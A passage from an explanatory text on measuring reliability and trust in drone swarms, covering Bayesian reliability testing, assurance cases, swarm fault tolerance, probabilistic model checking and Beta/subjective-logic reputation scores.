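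Testers can measure software reliability in some cases. If the target is 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, the 50 drones could finish the test in under a month. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case. Because it probably isn't possible in every case, he expects standards to leave it out, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test that takes a million years for a flight computer takes 16 days.

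### Adding prior knowledge conservatively

The 95 percent in the 3/t rule is the minimum probability that software with a failure rate above 3/t would have failed during the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it as a measure of how severely the test challenges an unreliable system. It is easily misread as a 95 percent chance that the failure rate lies below 3/t.

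The engineer needs a prior to assign probabilities to possible failure rates. When the data contain few or no failures, the choice of prior largely determines the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the assumptions needed to complete a prior can lead to dangerously unsound reasoning in such cases.

With *conservative Bayesian inference*, an engineer needs to state only the prior beliefs she can defend. Suppose her experience with similar programs makes her 80 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ per hour. Many priors fit that statement, and she uses the one that leaves her least confident in the software after the test.

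Say she wants to claim a rate of at most 10⁻³ after 1,000 clean hours. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80 percent exactly at 10⁻⁴, and the other 20 percent just above 10⁻³, where the software breaks the claim but still has the best chance of passing the test. Her confidence in the claim is then at least

0.8e^(−0.1) / (0.8e^(−0.1) + 0.2e^(−1)) ≈ 0.91

If she had started at 50 percent, it would be 0.71. If she wanted to claim 10⁻⁴, the rate she started with, the clean test would leave her confidence at 80 percent, because the pessimistic prior would put the remaining 20 percent just above 10⁻⁴, too close for any test to distinguish. The method makes the large contribution of prior belief visible, but it cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁹ from 1,000 hours of testing.

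Researchers first developed this approach for systems such as nuclear protection software, and assumed that testing would produce no failures. AI systems do fail in operation, so the 2019 paper on road testing extended the calculation to records that contain failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists later additions by others. Bishop and colleagues propose "confidence bootstrapping", which means deploying autonomous vehicles in stages. A short, cautious first stage limits the harm if the software is bad, and each stretch of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. The rescue service might, for example, fly five drones over squares that people will search anyway before it relies on fifty.

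### Updates and new surroundings

A failure-free record applies only to the software version and environment in which it was collected. Suppose the drones have flown 30,000 hours without a failure when the manufacturer sends an update that fixes a minor bug in the detector. The fix may have introduced another bug, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. They see no way to become confident in the new version except to run it for a long time. Strictly, then, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero. After 100 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is 3 in 100 per hour, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the old version.

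This seems too harsh when the change is small. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, whose work the 2026 paper describes, apply evidence about the old version to the new one if the assessor can assume that the new version is an improvement. The conclusion then depends heavily on that assumption, which needs evidence of its own. Such evidence may be hard to find for a detector retrained on new pictures, since retraining can alter its output for any picture.

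A change of environment has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because there was no way to measure how much "stress" an environment puts on software. An engineer can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry in use, but it is less clear what the equivalent test would be for a detector.

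The rule can mislead because it assumes a constant failure rate, which the Patriot battery at Dhahran didn't have. Its uncorrected software would probably have passed a hundred two-hour tests, because each restart reset its clock. Those 200 clean hours would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.5 percent per hour, which gives about a 74 percent chance of getting through 20 hours, even though the system always lost track of Scuds at that point.

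### Confidence in an assurance case

No single test covers all of this, so safety engineers write a safety argument, also called an *assurance case*. The main claim might be that the drones are fit to search this town. Three other claims could support it: that the camera can see through the dust, that the detector's training pictures resemble local rubble, and that the crew will keep the drones out of heavy smoke.

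The engineer might put her confidence in these claims at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. If she needs all three to hold and thinks her doubts about them are independent, she multiplies the numbers and gets 0.77. Published methods are more elaborate. Rushby (2017) mentions some that use Bayesian networks and others that use evidential reasoning, which distinguishes doubting a claim from not knowing whether it is true.

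NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The people who propose these techniques usually support them with an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, such as the 0.77 above, rather than with a controlled experiment or a comparison with the historical record.

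Rushby replies that officials already accept different amounts of assurance and should know what they give up when they accept less. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for Level D. If meeting 71 objectives makes a compelling case, meeting 26 must make a weaker one, and someone should be able to say how much weaker. This is a good reason to want a measure, but it doesn't show that any existing measure works.

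In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) calculate confidence more cautiously. Assurance 2.0, their approach to writing such cases, first requires a justification that no remaining doubt would overturn. They then measure confidence using elementary results such as the Fréchet bounds, which hold however the doubts are related. In the drone's case, the doubts are 5, 10 and 10 percent. At worst they never overlap, so they add up to 25 percent and leave a confidence of 0.75. At best they overlap as much as possible, so the total doubt is 10 percent and the confidence is 0.90. The engineer can report this range without assuming that her doubts are independent.

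Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway used against earlier methods. This answers the mathematical part of the criticism but not the rest, because a sound way of adding doubts can't establish whether the doubt about the camera should have been 5 percent or 20 percent. The bounds also become very wide in a large case. With 20 necessary claims at 0.95 each, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and even if the claims are fully independent, the result is only 0.36.

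Doubt about an argument matters most when its conclusion is extreme. Suppose an assurance case concludes that a system fails once in 10⁹ hours, and there is a 1 percent chance that the case contains a serious mistake, in which event the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or a thousand times what the case claims, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The worry isn't hypothetical. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses in support of such tiny probabilities have often been wrong, and that human wickedness is not the explanation. An engineer who can't get her doubt about the argument well below 1 percent gains little by improving the 10⁻⁹.

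### Neural networks

The drone's detector is likely to be a neural network, which learns from labelled pictures, so nobody can check its rules by reading its code. For this layer, DiLuoffo and Michalson turn to methods that measure how much someone must alter a picture to change the network's answer. One, CLEVER, starts from the margin between the network's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. It then samples altered pictures to estimate the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink as the picture changes. If the margin is 0.6 and it can fall by at most 2 for each unit of change, no alteration smaller than 0.3 can flip the answer. CLEVER's result is approximate because it relies on sampling, while a related method, CNN-Cert, computes a guaranteed limit.

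Such a distance is useful for assessing an attacker who alters a few pixels, but much less useful for assessing dust on the lens, which changes the whole picture by far more than 0.3. DiLuoffo also produced his bands for AI robustness by running a simulated distance from 0 to 1 in small steps, not by testing a network.

A newer approach, *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025), also considers where the network's knowledge came from. It runs a second calculation alongside the network, with one "trust node" for each neuron. Every input and learned parameter has an *opinion*, a trust score divided into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Each node discounts the opinion on an input by the opinion on the parameter that acts on it, then averages the results. The parameter opinions form during training and depend on how much the designers trust the labels. The final prediction therefore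 comes with an opinion about the evidence behind it.

In experiments, PaTAS flagged accurate predictions that relied on parameters learned from corrupted data, a problem an accuracy score can't reveal. It also detected images to which an attacker had added a patch, without any information about what the patch looked like.

Someone has to supply PaTAS with opinions on the inputs and the training labels, and its ability to recognise unfamiliar or corrupted inputs comes mostly from those opinions. It also ignores the size of the network's weights, so an input that barely affects the answer can count as much as one that decides it. Ouattara and colleagues state that their output is not a probability of being correct, so the engineer can't compare a PaTAS belief of 0.9 with her threshold of 0.9. To check the software against that threshold, she still has to test it with considerably more than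 20 dummies hidden in the rubble.

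## Estimating whether a whole swarm will complete its mission

Suppose the engineer estimates from tests that each drone's reliability is 0.95 for one flight, but the rescue service wants to know whether the swarm will finish the search. Averaging the drones' scores gives 0.95, which could be much too high or too low as an estimate of the swarm's chance of finishing, because the average doesn't account for how many drones the mission needs or whether they tend to fail together.

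### Spare drones and shared faults

Take a group of ten drones that can finish its part of the town as long as eight of them keep working. Reliability engineers call this a *k-out-of-n system*, one that works if at least k of its n parts work. If each drone works with probability p and the drones fail independently, the probability that exactly i of them work is

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i drones from n. With p = 0.95, the probabilities that ten, nine and eight drones work add up to

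0.599 + 0.315 + 0.075 ≈ 0.9885

The group succeeds 98.85 percent of the time. If the mission needed all ten drones, it would succeed only 59.9 percent of the time, although the average score would still be 0.95.

Now add a 2 percent chance of a software fault that grounds every drone at once. The group succeeds only if that fault stays away and at least eight drones avoid faults of their own:

0.98 × 0.9885 ≈ 0.969

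The shared fault raises the chance of failure from 1.15 to 3.13 percent and accounts for almost two-thirds of the new total. That increase can change the decision to fly. If the loss from a failed mission is 50 times the gain from a successful one, the threshold C / (C + B) is 50/51, or about 0.98. The service should then send the drones if the chance of failure is 1.15 percent, but keep them on the ground if it is 3.13 percent.

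As with the two cameras from one batch, the individual scores may not show the problem. If the 0.95 already includes the shared fault, each drone's separate faults must be rarer, at about 3.1 percent, and the group succeeds 97.7 percent of the time. It still fails twice as often as it would if all failures were independent.

Spare drones don't help against a shared fault. With twelve drones instead of ten, and eight still needed, separate faults would ruin only about one mission in 5,000. But the shared fault would still keep the group's success rate below 98 percent, however many drones the service added.

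Drones can fail together, as they did at the Sydney light show. If each drone independently had a 1% chance of falling during a show, a show of that size would lose about ten drones on average, and would almost never lose as many as fell that evening.

The probability of a shared fault is also harder to measure than the reliability of one drone. When 50 drones fly one mission, the engineer gets 50 trials of the camera but only one trial of a fault that could ground them all. By the 3/n rule, she would need about 150 missions without a shared fault to show that its probability is below 2 percent. After ten clean missions, she couldn't rule out a probability of 20 percent.

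### Robots that hold the others back

The k-out-of-n model assumes that a failed drone simply stops contributing. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested what happens when a failed robot gets in the way. They used ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots, which had to travel as a group toward an infra-red beacon.

No e-puck in the experiment could find the beacon alone, because its beacon sensor detected only whether the light reached it. Robots at the front of the group blocked the light from those behind. The lit robots kept slightly farther from their neighbours than the shaded ones did, which made the whole group drift toward the beacon. This worked only in groups of at least five robots.

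Bjerknes and Winfield considered three ways for a robot to fail. A robot that loses all power becomes an obstacle that the others go around. One that loses its infra-red sensors may wander off. The worst case is a robot whose motors fail while its sensors and signals keep working. The others still detect it as a member of the group and keep turning toward it, which holds the swarm back.

The researchers measured how long the swarm took to get clear of a failed robot, against a baseline of 328 seconds, the time it would need if the failure didn't slow it down. The swarm took 387 seconds on average to get clear of one dead robot and 879 to get clear of one with failed motors. When two robots lost their motors at the same time, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and even then as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

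In this task, a larger swarm copes worse with a failed robot, even though it has more spare robots. The diameter of a swarm of N robots grows in proportion to √N, so a larger swarm has farther to go before it leaves the failed robot behind. It also moves more slowly, at a speed proportional to 1/√N. The escape time is therefore proportional to N, at about 88 seconds per robot, or 15 minutes for ten robots and 59 minutes for forty.

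A swarm can lose more robots while it is getting clear of an earlier failure. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, and that the swarm can tolerate one failed robot in ten. On those figures, a swarm of ten should lose about 0.3 robots while getting clear, and it can tolerate one. A swarm of forty should lose about 4.6 and can tolerate four, so their model gives it a reliability of only 0.5. While failures are fairly rare, the expected number grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, but the tolerable number grows only in proportion to it, so a large enough swarm will stop moving. If robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 would have about 70 robots instead of 20.

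The figure for forty robots is a calculation, since the experiments never used more than ten. The eight-hour figure comes from a study of 13 robots of other makes, and Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that their e-pucks failed more often. The one-in-ten rule is an extrapolation from the ten-robot trials. The exact size at which the swarm fails is therefore uncertain, but the argument about how failures and escape times grow is convincing for this task. It also refutes the common assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default, because this swarm is a counterexample.

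It applies less directly to the rescue. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, which needs several robots to interact, from parallel work, which any one robot could do alone but more slowly. Searching squares is mostly parallel work, so a drone that crashes only delays the search, provided another drone takes over its squares. A drone with a fogged camera and a working radio does more damage, because it keeps reporting squares as clear and the others stop looking there. A k-out-of-n calculation that treats this drone as merely missing will overestimate the swarm's chance of completing its mission.

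Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that robots in large swarms need something like an immune system to detect and deal with failed neighbours. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues for dealing with a robot before its fault hinders the swarm, since many faults develop gradually. In almost all of the paper's test cases, this worked at least as well as waiting for the robot to fail.

### Checking a model of the mission

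A count of working drones also leaves out distance, batteries and time. *Probabilistic model checking* can include them. The engineer describes the swarm as a set of states, with a rate for each possible move between them. She then writes down a property, such as "the drones search every square within an hour", and a program called a model checker computes the probability that it holds, based on all the ways the mission could unfold.

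A very small model shows how the rates become a probability. Divide the area around the base into rings, and suppose a drone crosses a ring in one minute on average, so that it moves on at a rate of 1 per minute. Suppose it also fails at a rate of 0.02 per minute. The chance that it moves on before it fails is

1 / (1 + 0.02) ≈ 0.980

and the chance that it crosses three rings is 0.980³, or about 0.94. A model checker performs the same kind of calculation for models with millions of states.

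In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues built such a model for a simulated swarm that delivers parcels. It divides the map into seven rings around a hub. Each drone has one of four battery levels, and its battery drains while it is away from the hub. In every ring, a drone also risks a collision or another unexplained failure. An allocator gives each free drone its next parcel, starting with the nearest.

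The model answers two questions. One is whether a particular drone will reach its destination. The other is whether the swarm will deliver everything, which Gu and colleagues write as

P=? [ F≤t c = [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] ]

Here c lists the number of undelivered parcels in each of the seven rings, and F≤t means "at some point within time t". The formula represents the probability that all seven numbers reach zero by then. The simulator sends the drones' current positions and battery levels to the model during the mission, so the operator sees an up-to-date probability. The model can also estimate how that probability would change if she added or removed a drone.

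This is much closer to what an operator needs than an average of component scores, but Gu and colleagues still assume that the drones fail independently, as in the simple k-out-of-n calculation. An engineer could correct this by adding one variable that records whether a shared fault has occurred. This would at most double the number of states, but she would still have to find the rate of shared faults.

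### What operators did with the prediction

Gu and colleagues tested the calculation without participants and left tests with operators for later. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, then recruited 60 people to run simulated deliveries with an adapted version of the model. Each participant had six minutes and a budget of £2,000 to deliver 40 parcels, and could add or remove drones during the task. Extra drones sped up the work but cost more. Everyone did the task twice, once with and once without an on-screen prediction of the time by which the swarm would have a 99 percent chance of finishing.

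Participants delivered 39.55 parcels on average with the prediction and 38.80 without it. The averages differ little because nearly everyone came close to 40. The difference is clearer in the number who delivered all 40 in time, which was 46 of the 60 with the prediction and 29 without it.

The next experiment weakens this evidence for the model. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues showed 60 other people a dummy prediction of when they would finish, chosen at random from 200 to 400 seconds in the future. As before, 46 of the 60 finished in time with the prediction on the screen, compared with 25 without it. The predicted finish was always at least 200 seconds away, even when only one parcel remained, so it kept making people look late. They flew more drones, which delivered the parcels faster.

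The accurate prediction may have helped people to spend less. With it, 35 participants finished on time and within 10 percent of the budget, compared with 25 with the dummy prediction. In each experiment, 19 did so without any prediction. However, the 35 and the 25 come from different groups of people.

These results show that a swarm-level number can change what operators do, but better performance doesn't prove that the number is right. They provide little evidence about trust in unreliable drones, because Abioye and colleagues had removed random drone failures from the model to spare participants the stress. The researchers also gave participants a trust questionnaire but didn't analyse the answers, which failed a standard check of whether the items measure the same thing.

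### How the number of states grows

In Gu and colleagues' model, one drone with five parcels to deliver has about 1,100 states. Two drones have 79,000, three have 4.8 million, four have 270 million and five have 12 billion. An exact check took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five.

The numbers grow this fast because a state of the swarm includes the state of every drone. If each drone can be in one of five states (say searching, returning, charging, waiting or broken), each added drone multiplies the number of joint states by five, so ten drones have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint states.

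An alternative is sampling, in which the program simulates the mission many times and counts the successes. This gave Gu and colleagues an answer for four drones within a second. In 100 trials for each number of drones, the estimate was never more than 2 percent from the exact value. That is accurate enough for deciding whether to send another drone, but not for telling the group with the shared fault from the group without it, since their chances of success also differ by 2 percentage points. More runs would reduce the error, but halving it takes about four times as many.

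If the drones are interchangeable, another way to reduce the model's size is to record only how many drones are in each state. There are 1,001 ways to divide ten drones among five states, so the model shrinks by a factor of almost 10,000.

| Drones | Joint states, with each drone tracked | States, with drones only counted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 50 | about 9 × 10³⁴ | 316,251 |
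| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |

The smaller model's rates have to account for the number of drones in each state. If six drones are searching and each breaks down at a rate of 0.02 per minute, the count of searching drones drops from six to five at a rate of 0.12 per minute. If the drones are identical and affect one another only through these counts, the smaller model gives exactly the same probabilities as the larger one.

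Gu and colleagues use this shortcut for the parcels but track each drone individually. Their model records how many parcels are left in each ring, not which ones, so with one drone, each extra parcel in the nearest ring adds only 120 states.

Counting discards the drones' identities. The model can record that one drone is broken but not that it is drone 17, and it can't represent that only drone 31 has a link to both drone 17 and the base. It also can't give one drone a higher failure rate than the others. The engineer can restore some of this detail by adding states. Tracking drone 17 separately and counting the other nine takes 3,575 states instead of 1,001. If all ten drones differ, the model again needs 9,765,625 states.

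Checking a swarm takes little computation when every member is equally trustworthy, but people score members individually to find out which ones are less trustworthy. A compromise is to sort the drones into a few classes. With five reliable drones and five doubtful ones, a model that counts each class separately has 15,876 states, but it treats every doubtful drone as equally doubtful.

### Stating trust between agents as a formula

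So far the property has described the mission, and trust has come in only when someone compares the property's probability with a threshold. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, make trust part of the property itself. Their logic, PRTL*, can express what one agent believes about another and how far it trusts the other to do something. It separates *competence trust*, whether the other agent is able to do the task, from *disposition trust*, whether it is willing.

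They illustrate the logic with a game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and he then either splits the 40 equally or keeps it all. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be a long-term investor, who would share, or an opportunist, who wouldn't. One formula, in words, is "Alice trusts Bob, with probability at least 0.5, to be willing to share the money in the next step." To check it, the model takes the probability of sharing for each kind of Bob and weights it by Alice's belief:

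0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The formula is therefore true. Alice's competence trust is 1, because either kind of Bob is able to share. The distinction between being able to do something and doing it also applies to drones. Drone 31 may be able to relay a message but fly home to charge instead, because its program gives charging higher priority.

The calculation is questionable because it uses the fact that an investor would share, which Alice doesn't know. She puts the chance at only three-quarters, so by her own estimates the probability that Bob will share is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that defining disposition trust by the trustor's expectations might be more natural, and they describe how to do so. They kept the simpler version to avoid complications when one agent reasons about another's trust. With that version, a drone could not compute its trust in a neighbour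 unless it knew the neighbour's program.

Checking a PRTL* formula is *undecidable* in general, which means that no program can give the right answer for every model and every formula. Unlike the problem of having too many states, this can't be solved with a bigger computer. The difficulty arises because an agent's beliefs depend on everything it has observed, so even a system with a few physical states can pass through infinitely many states of belief. Checking remains undecidable even when the formula concerns only one agent's beliefs.

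Huang and colleagues restore decidability by restricting what the logic's formulas may express. One restricted version drops "until" and "always", so a formula can describe only a fixed number of steps ahead, and limits the layers of belief about belief. Checking a formula in this version can still take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

Another version keeps "until" and "always" but allows only one agent's beliefs, with no beliefs about beliefs. The agents' goals and intentions must not depend on what they believe, and there are further conditions on how beliefs change. The memory needed then grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

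The fastest version checks only whether an agent has a given probability of eventually becoming certain of something permanent whenever it has happened. An engineer could use it to check whether, after a drone breaks down for good, the base has at least a 0.95 probability of eventually becoming certain of the breakdown. The running time is polynomial in the number of states in the model, but a model that tracks 50 drones individually has about 9 × 10³⁴ states, so even this version needs a small swarm or a much simplified model.

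As of 2019, Huang and colleagues had not yet built a model checker for PRTL*. They thought the best candidate for one was the version of the logic that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, because the other versions were too restrictive to be very practical. For now, the logic is more useful for defining precisely what "drone 17 trusts drone 31" means than for calculating whether drone 17 should trust drone 31.

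Model checking can also test a swarm's rules for using trust scores. Aldini (2016), in *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems*, notes that designers usually test such rules by simulation or game theory, and considers the lack of formal checking a weakness. In his framework, an agent requests a service from another only if its trust in that agent reaches a threshold. Agents can join and leave groups, and they rate one another after each exchange.

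A simulation samples some of the ways an attacker might behave, while an exhaustive check covers all those the model allows. In an *on-off attack*, for instance, a drone alternates between honest and false reports so that its score never falls far enough for the others to exclude it. A model checker could search for any sequence of reports that sends the swarm away from occupied squares while keeping the attacker's score above the exclusion threshold. The result would depend on how much each false report lowers the score, which Aldini leaves to the designer's choice of trust model.

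## Scoring swarm members from their record of behaviour

Many trust models calculate a score from counts of good and bad behaviour. For example, drone 31 counts how often drone 17 has behaved well and how often it has behaved badly.

### Counting good and bad conduct

A common formula for this comes from online trading. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed it for rating buyers and sellers who had never dealt with each other. After r good and s bad observations, the score is

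(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

If drone 31 has checked 20 of drone 17's reports and found 18 right and 2 wrong, the score is 19/22, or 0.864.

The plain success rate would be 0.9. The score is lower because of the prior, which treats every long-run success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first observation. Bayes' rule then shifts the probability toward the rates that fit the record. The result is a *Beta distribution* with parameters α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, and the score is its mean, α / (α + β). This has the same effect as starting the tally with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. (The 11/12 for a company's eleventh program came from the same rule.)

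Besides its mean, the distribution gives the probability that drone 17's true success rate is above 0.9, which is still about 35 percent after 18 successes and 2 failures. A drone with a threshold of 0.9 should reject drone 17 for now, but eight more correct reports in a row would bring drone 17's score up to the threshold.

The formula does not define good conduct. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (Bhatt, Penumatsa and Kumar, 2025) describes a radio protocol in which drones lose trust for dropping messages, breaking the rules for sharing the channel or failing to cooperate. Under that definition, a drone with a fogged camera can score close to 1 if it relays messages properly.

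Drone 17's search reports can't be scored until another drone checks them. Other drones rarely check a "clear" report, because they stop looking at that square. If drone 31 also counted 80 unchecked reports as good because no errors had been reported, drone 17's score would rise to 99/102, or 0.97.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow an observation to be split between good and bad, or to be given a weight. If a drone finds the survivor but reports the wrong position, its report could count as half good and half bad. A correct report about an open car park could count as a tenth of an observation, so that a drone can't earn a high score from easy squares.

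### Separating doubt from a bad record

A drone with no record can have a score of 0.5, and so can one that was right 50 times and wrong 50 times. A few new checks could change the first drone's score a lot but would hardly change the second's.

Subjective logic keeps the two cases apart by turning the tally into an opinion:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

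| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.864 |
| No observations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.5 |

The score is the opinion's belief plus its uncertainty times the base rate. The base rate here is 0.5, as in the uniform prior. If nine in ten drones of the same model work well, a base rate of 0.9 makes more sense. A new drone then starts with a score of 0.9, and drone 17's score becomes 0.818 + 0.9 × 0.091, or 0.90.

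The 2 in these formulas is partly a convention. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) starts from four requirements: belief and disbelief must be in the same ratio as the good and bad evidence; belief, disbelief and uncertainty must add up to 1; uncertainty must be 1 when there is no evidence; and it must approach 0 as the evidence grows without limit. These requirements determine the formulas except for the constant, which sets how much evidence it takes to become confident. With 10 in place of 2, the uncertainty about drone 17 would be 0.33 instead of 0.091. Drones can therefore compare uncertainties only if they all use the same constant.

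### Taking another drone's word

Suppose drone 8 has never met drone 17 and asks drone 31 about it. Drone 31 sends the opinion (0.818, 0.091, 0.091). Drone 8 must reduce, or *discount*, this opinion according to how much it trusts drone 31 to judge other drones. In subjective logic, this trust is separate from trust in drone 31's own work, since a drone can search well and still misjudge its neighbours.

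Let drone 8's opinion of drone 31 as a judge be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The discounting rule that Jøsang and Ismail use multiplies drone 31's belief and disbelief by 0.8 and assigns the rest to uncertainty:

belief = 0.8 × 0.818 = 0.654

disbelief = 0.8 × 0.091 = 0.073

uncertainty = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.091 = 0.273

Drone 8 ends up with a score of 0.79 for drone 17 and three times as much uncertainty as drone 31 had. The extra uncertainty comes from drone 8's distrust of drone 31. This is reasonable, because a favourable report from an unreliable source gives drone 8 little information and does not prove that drone 17 is bad.

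*Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) uses a different rule, which multiplies by drone 31's whole score as a judge. With a base rate of 0.5, that score is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85, and the result is (0.695, 0.077, 0.227). The two rules differ more when the adviser is a complete stranger, whose advice gets no weight under the older rule and half weight under the newer one. If an attacker may have slipped drones into the swarm, the older rule is safer.

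Škorić and colleagues object that the older rule caps the number of observations a discounted opinion can be worth. Drone 8's discounted opinion is worth 5.3 observations, although drone 31 made 20. If drone 31 had made 2,000 observations with the same success rate, the discounted opinion would be worth 8.0, and further observations could never raise it above 8. Their alternative multiplies the observation counts instead, so a factor of 0.8 turns 20 observations into 16 and 2,000 into 1,600.

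That is more consistent, but the limit has merit. If there is a one in five chance that drone 31's judgements are worthless, drone 8 shouldn't become almost certain about drone 17 on drone 31's word alone, however many observations drone 31 reports. The evidence-based rule suits a swarm whose advisers are careless, but the older rule is better if an adviser may be lying.

Researchers can't yet test which discounting rule is right. Jøsang and colleagues say the field lacks a benchmark for validating models of discounting. In *Subjective logic operators in trust assessment*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues instead list properties that a good rule should have and propose rules that satisfy them.

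### Combining several reports

If drone 31 and drone 40 have each checked 20 different reports from drone 17, drone 8 can add their tallies. This is *fusion* in subjective logic. Ignoring discounting, two records of 18 good and 2 bad reports combine into one of 36 good and 4 bad. The score rises slightly, from 0.864 to 0.881, and the uncertainty falls by almost half, to 0.048.

Suppose drone 40 has never seen drone 17 and is repeating what it heard from drone 31. Drone 8 still has only 20 observations, but it counts them as 40. If ten drones repeat the same record and drone 8 adds up all ten versions, it gets a score of 0.896 and an uncertainty of 0.010. The uncertainty is about nine times too small, but the score has moved by only 0.03, so an engineer who monitors scores alone might not notice anything wrong.

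Reports from different senders aren't necessarily independent. Škorić and colleagues call two observations independent if knowing one doesn't change the probability of the other. One camera can make independent observations at different times, but if two cameras look through the same smoke, both may make the same mistake. Drones may also copy one another. In the model in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026), drones exchange reports with their neighbours and receive a higher reward when the reports agree, so a drone may report what its neighbours reported instead of what it sensed.

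A trust calculation can count evidence twice even when every observation is new. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tells Alice about two independent sets of experiments. If Alice discounts each of his opinions by her trust in him and then fuses them, her uncertainty is 0.345. If she fuses them first and discounts the result once, it is 0.449. The first method uses her trust in Bob twice, as if he were two people. The usual remedy is to arrange the calculation so that every link in the trust network appears only once. For some networks no such arrangement exists, and the program has to drop links and lose the evidence that came through them.

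For reports with the same origin, Jøsang and colleagues use *averaging fusion*, which averages the tallies instead of adding them. They compare this to a jury, whose verdict doesn't become more certain with more jurors because they all heard the same evidence. Ten copies of drone 31's record give the same opinion as one. But if the ten drones had watched different reports, averaging would discard nine-tenths of the evidence.

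A swarm can avoid much of this guesswork if each drone passes on only the counts it collected itself, labelled with its identity. Drone 8 can then recognise drone 31's record when it arrives by a second route, and avoid counting it twice. The labels don't help when two drones make the same error for the same reason, such as smoke obscuring both their cameras.

### Forgetting old conduct

Drone 17 may have made its 18 correct reports before its camera fogged. Jøsang and Ismail therefore shrink the old counts by a fixed factor each time a new observation arrives. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) shows the effect with a factor of 0.5. After five good observations, the score is 0.75, compared with 0.86 if old counts keep their full weight. One bad observation then lowers the first score to just under 0.5, but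 the second only to 0.75.

This quick response limits how certain the score can become. With a factor of 0.9, the remembered evidence never exceeds the equivalent of 10 observations, so a drone that never makes a mistake can't score above 11/12, or 0.917. With a factor of 0.85, the ceiling is 0.885, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude every drone, even those with perfect records. A threshold of 0.99 requires a factor of about 0.99, which makes the score slow to react.

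ElSalamouny and colleagues found no sound method in the literature for choosing the factor. One proposal is to set it to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of observations over which a drone's behaviour stays roughly the same, but the proposal includes no method for estimating m.

Bhatt and colleagues make forgetting depend on time instead. Their protocol multiplies both Beta parameters by e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the time since the last update and λ sets the speed of forgetting. They intend the score to reflect current behaviour. But multiplying α and β by the same factor k leaves the mean unchanged:

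kα / (kα + kβ) = α / (α + β)

A silent drone therefore keeps its score, while the evidence for that score loses weight. If the factor instead applies only to r and s, the two imaginary observations in the prior keep their full weight, and the score drifts back toward 0.5.

| Share of the old weight left | Score if α and β both decay | α + β | Score if only r and s decay | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
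| 100% | 0.864 | 22 | 0.864 | 0.091 |
| 50% | 0.864 | 11 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.864 | 2.2 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.864 | 0.22 | 0.536 | 0.909 |

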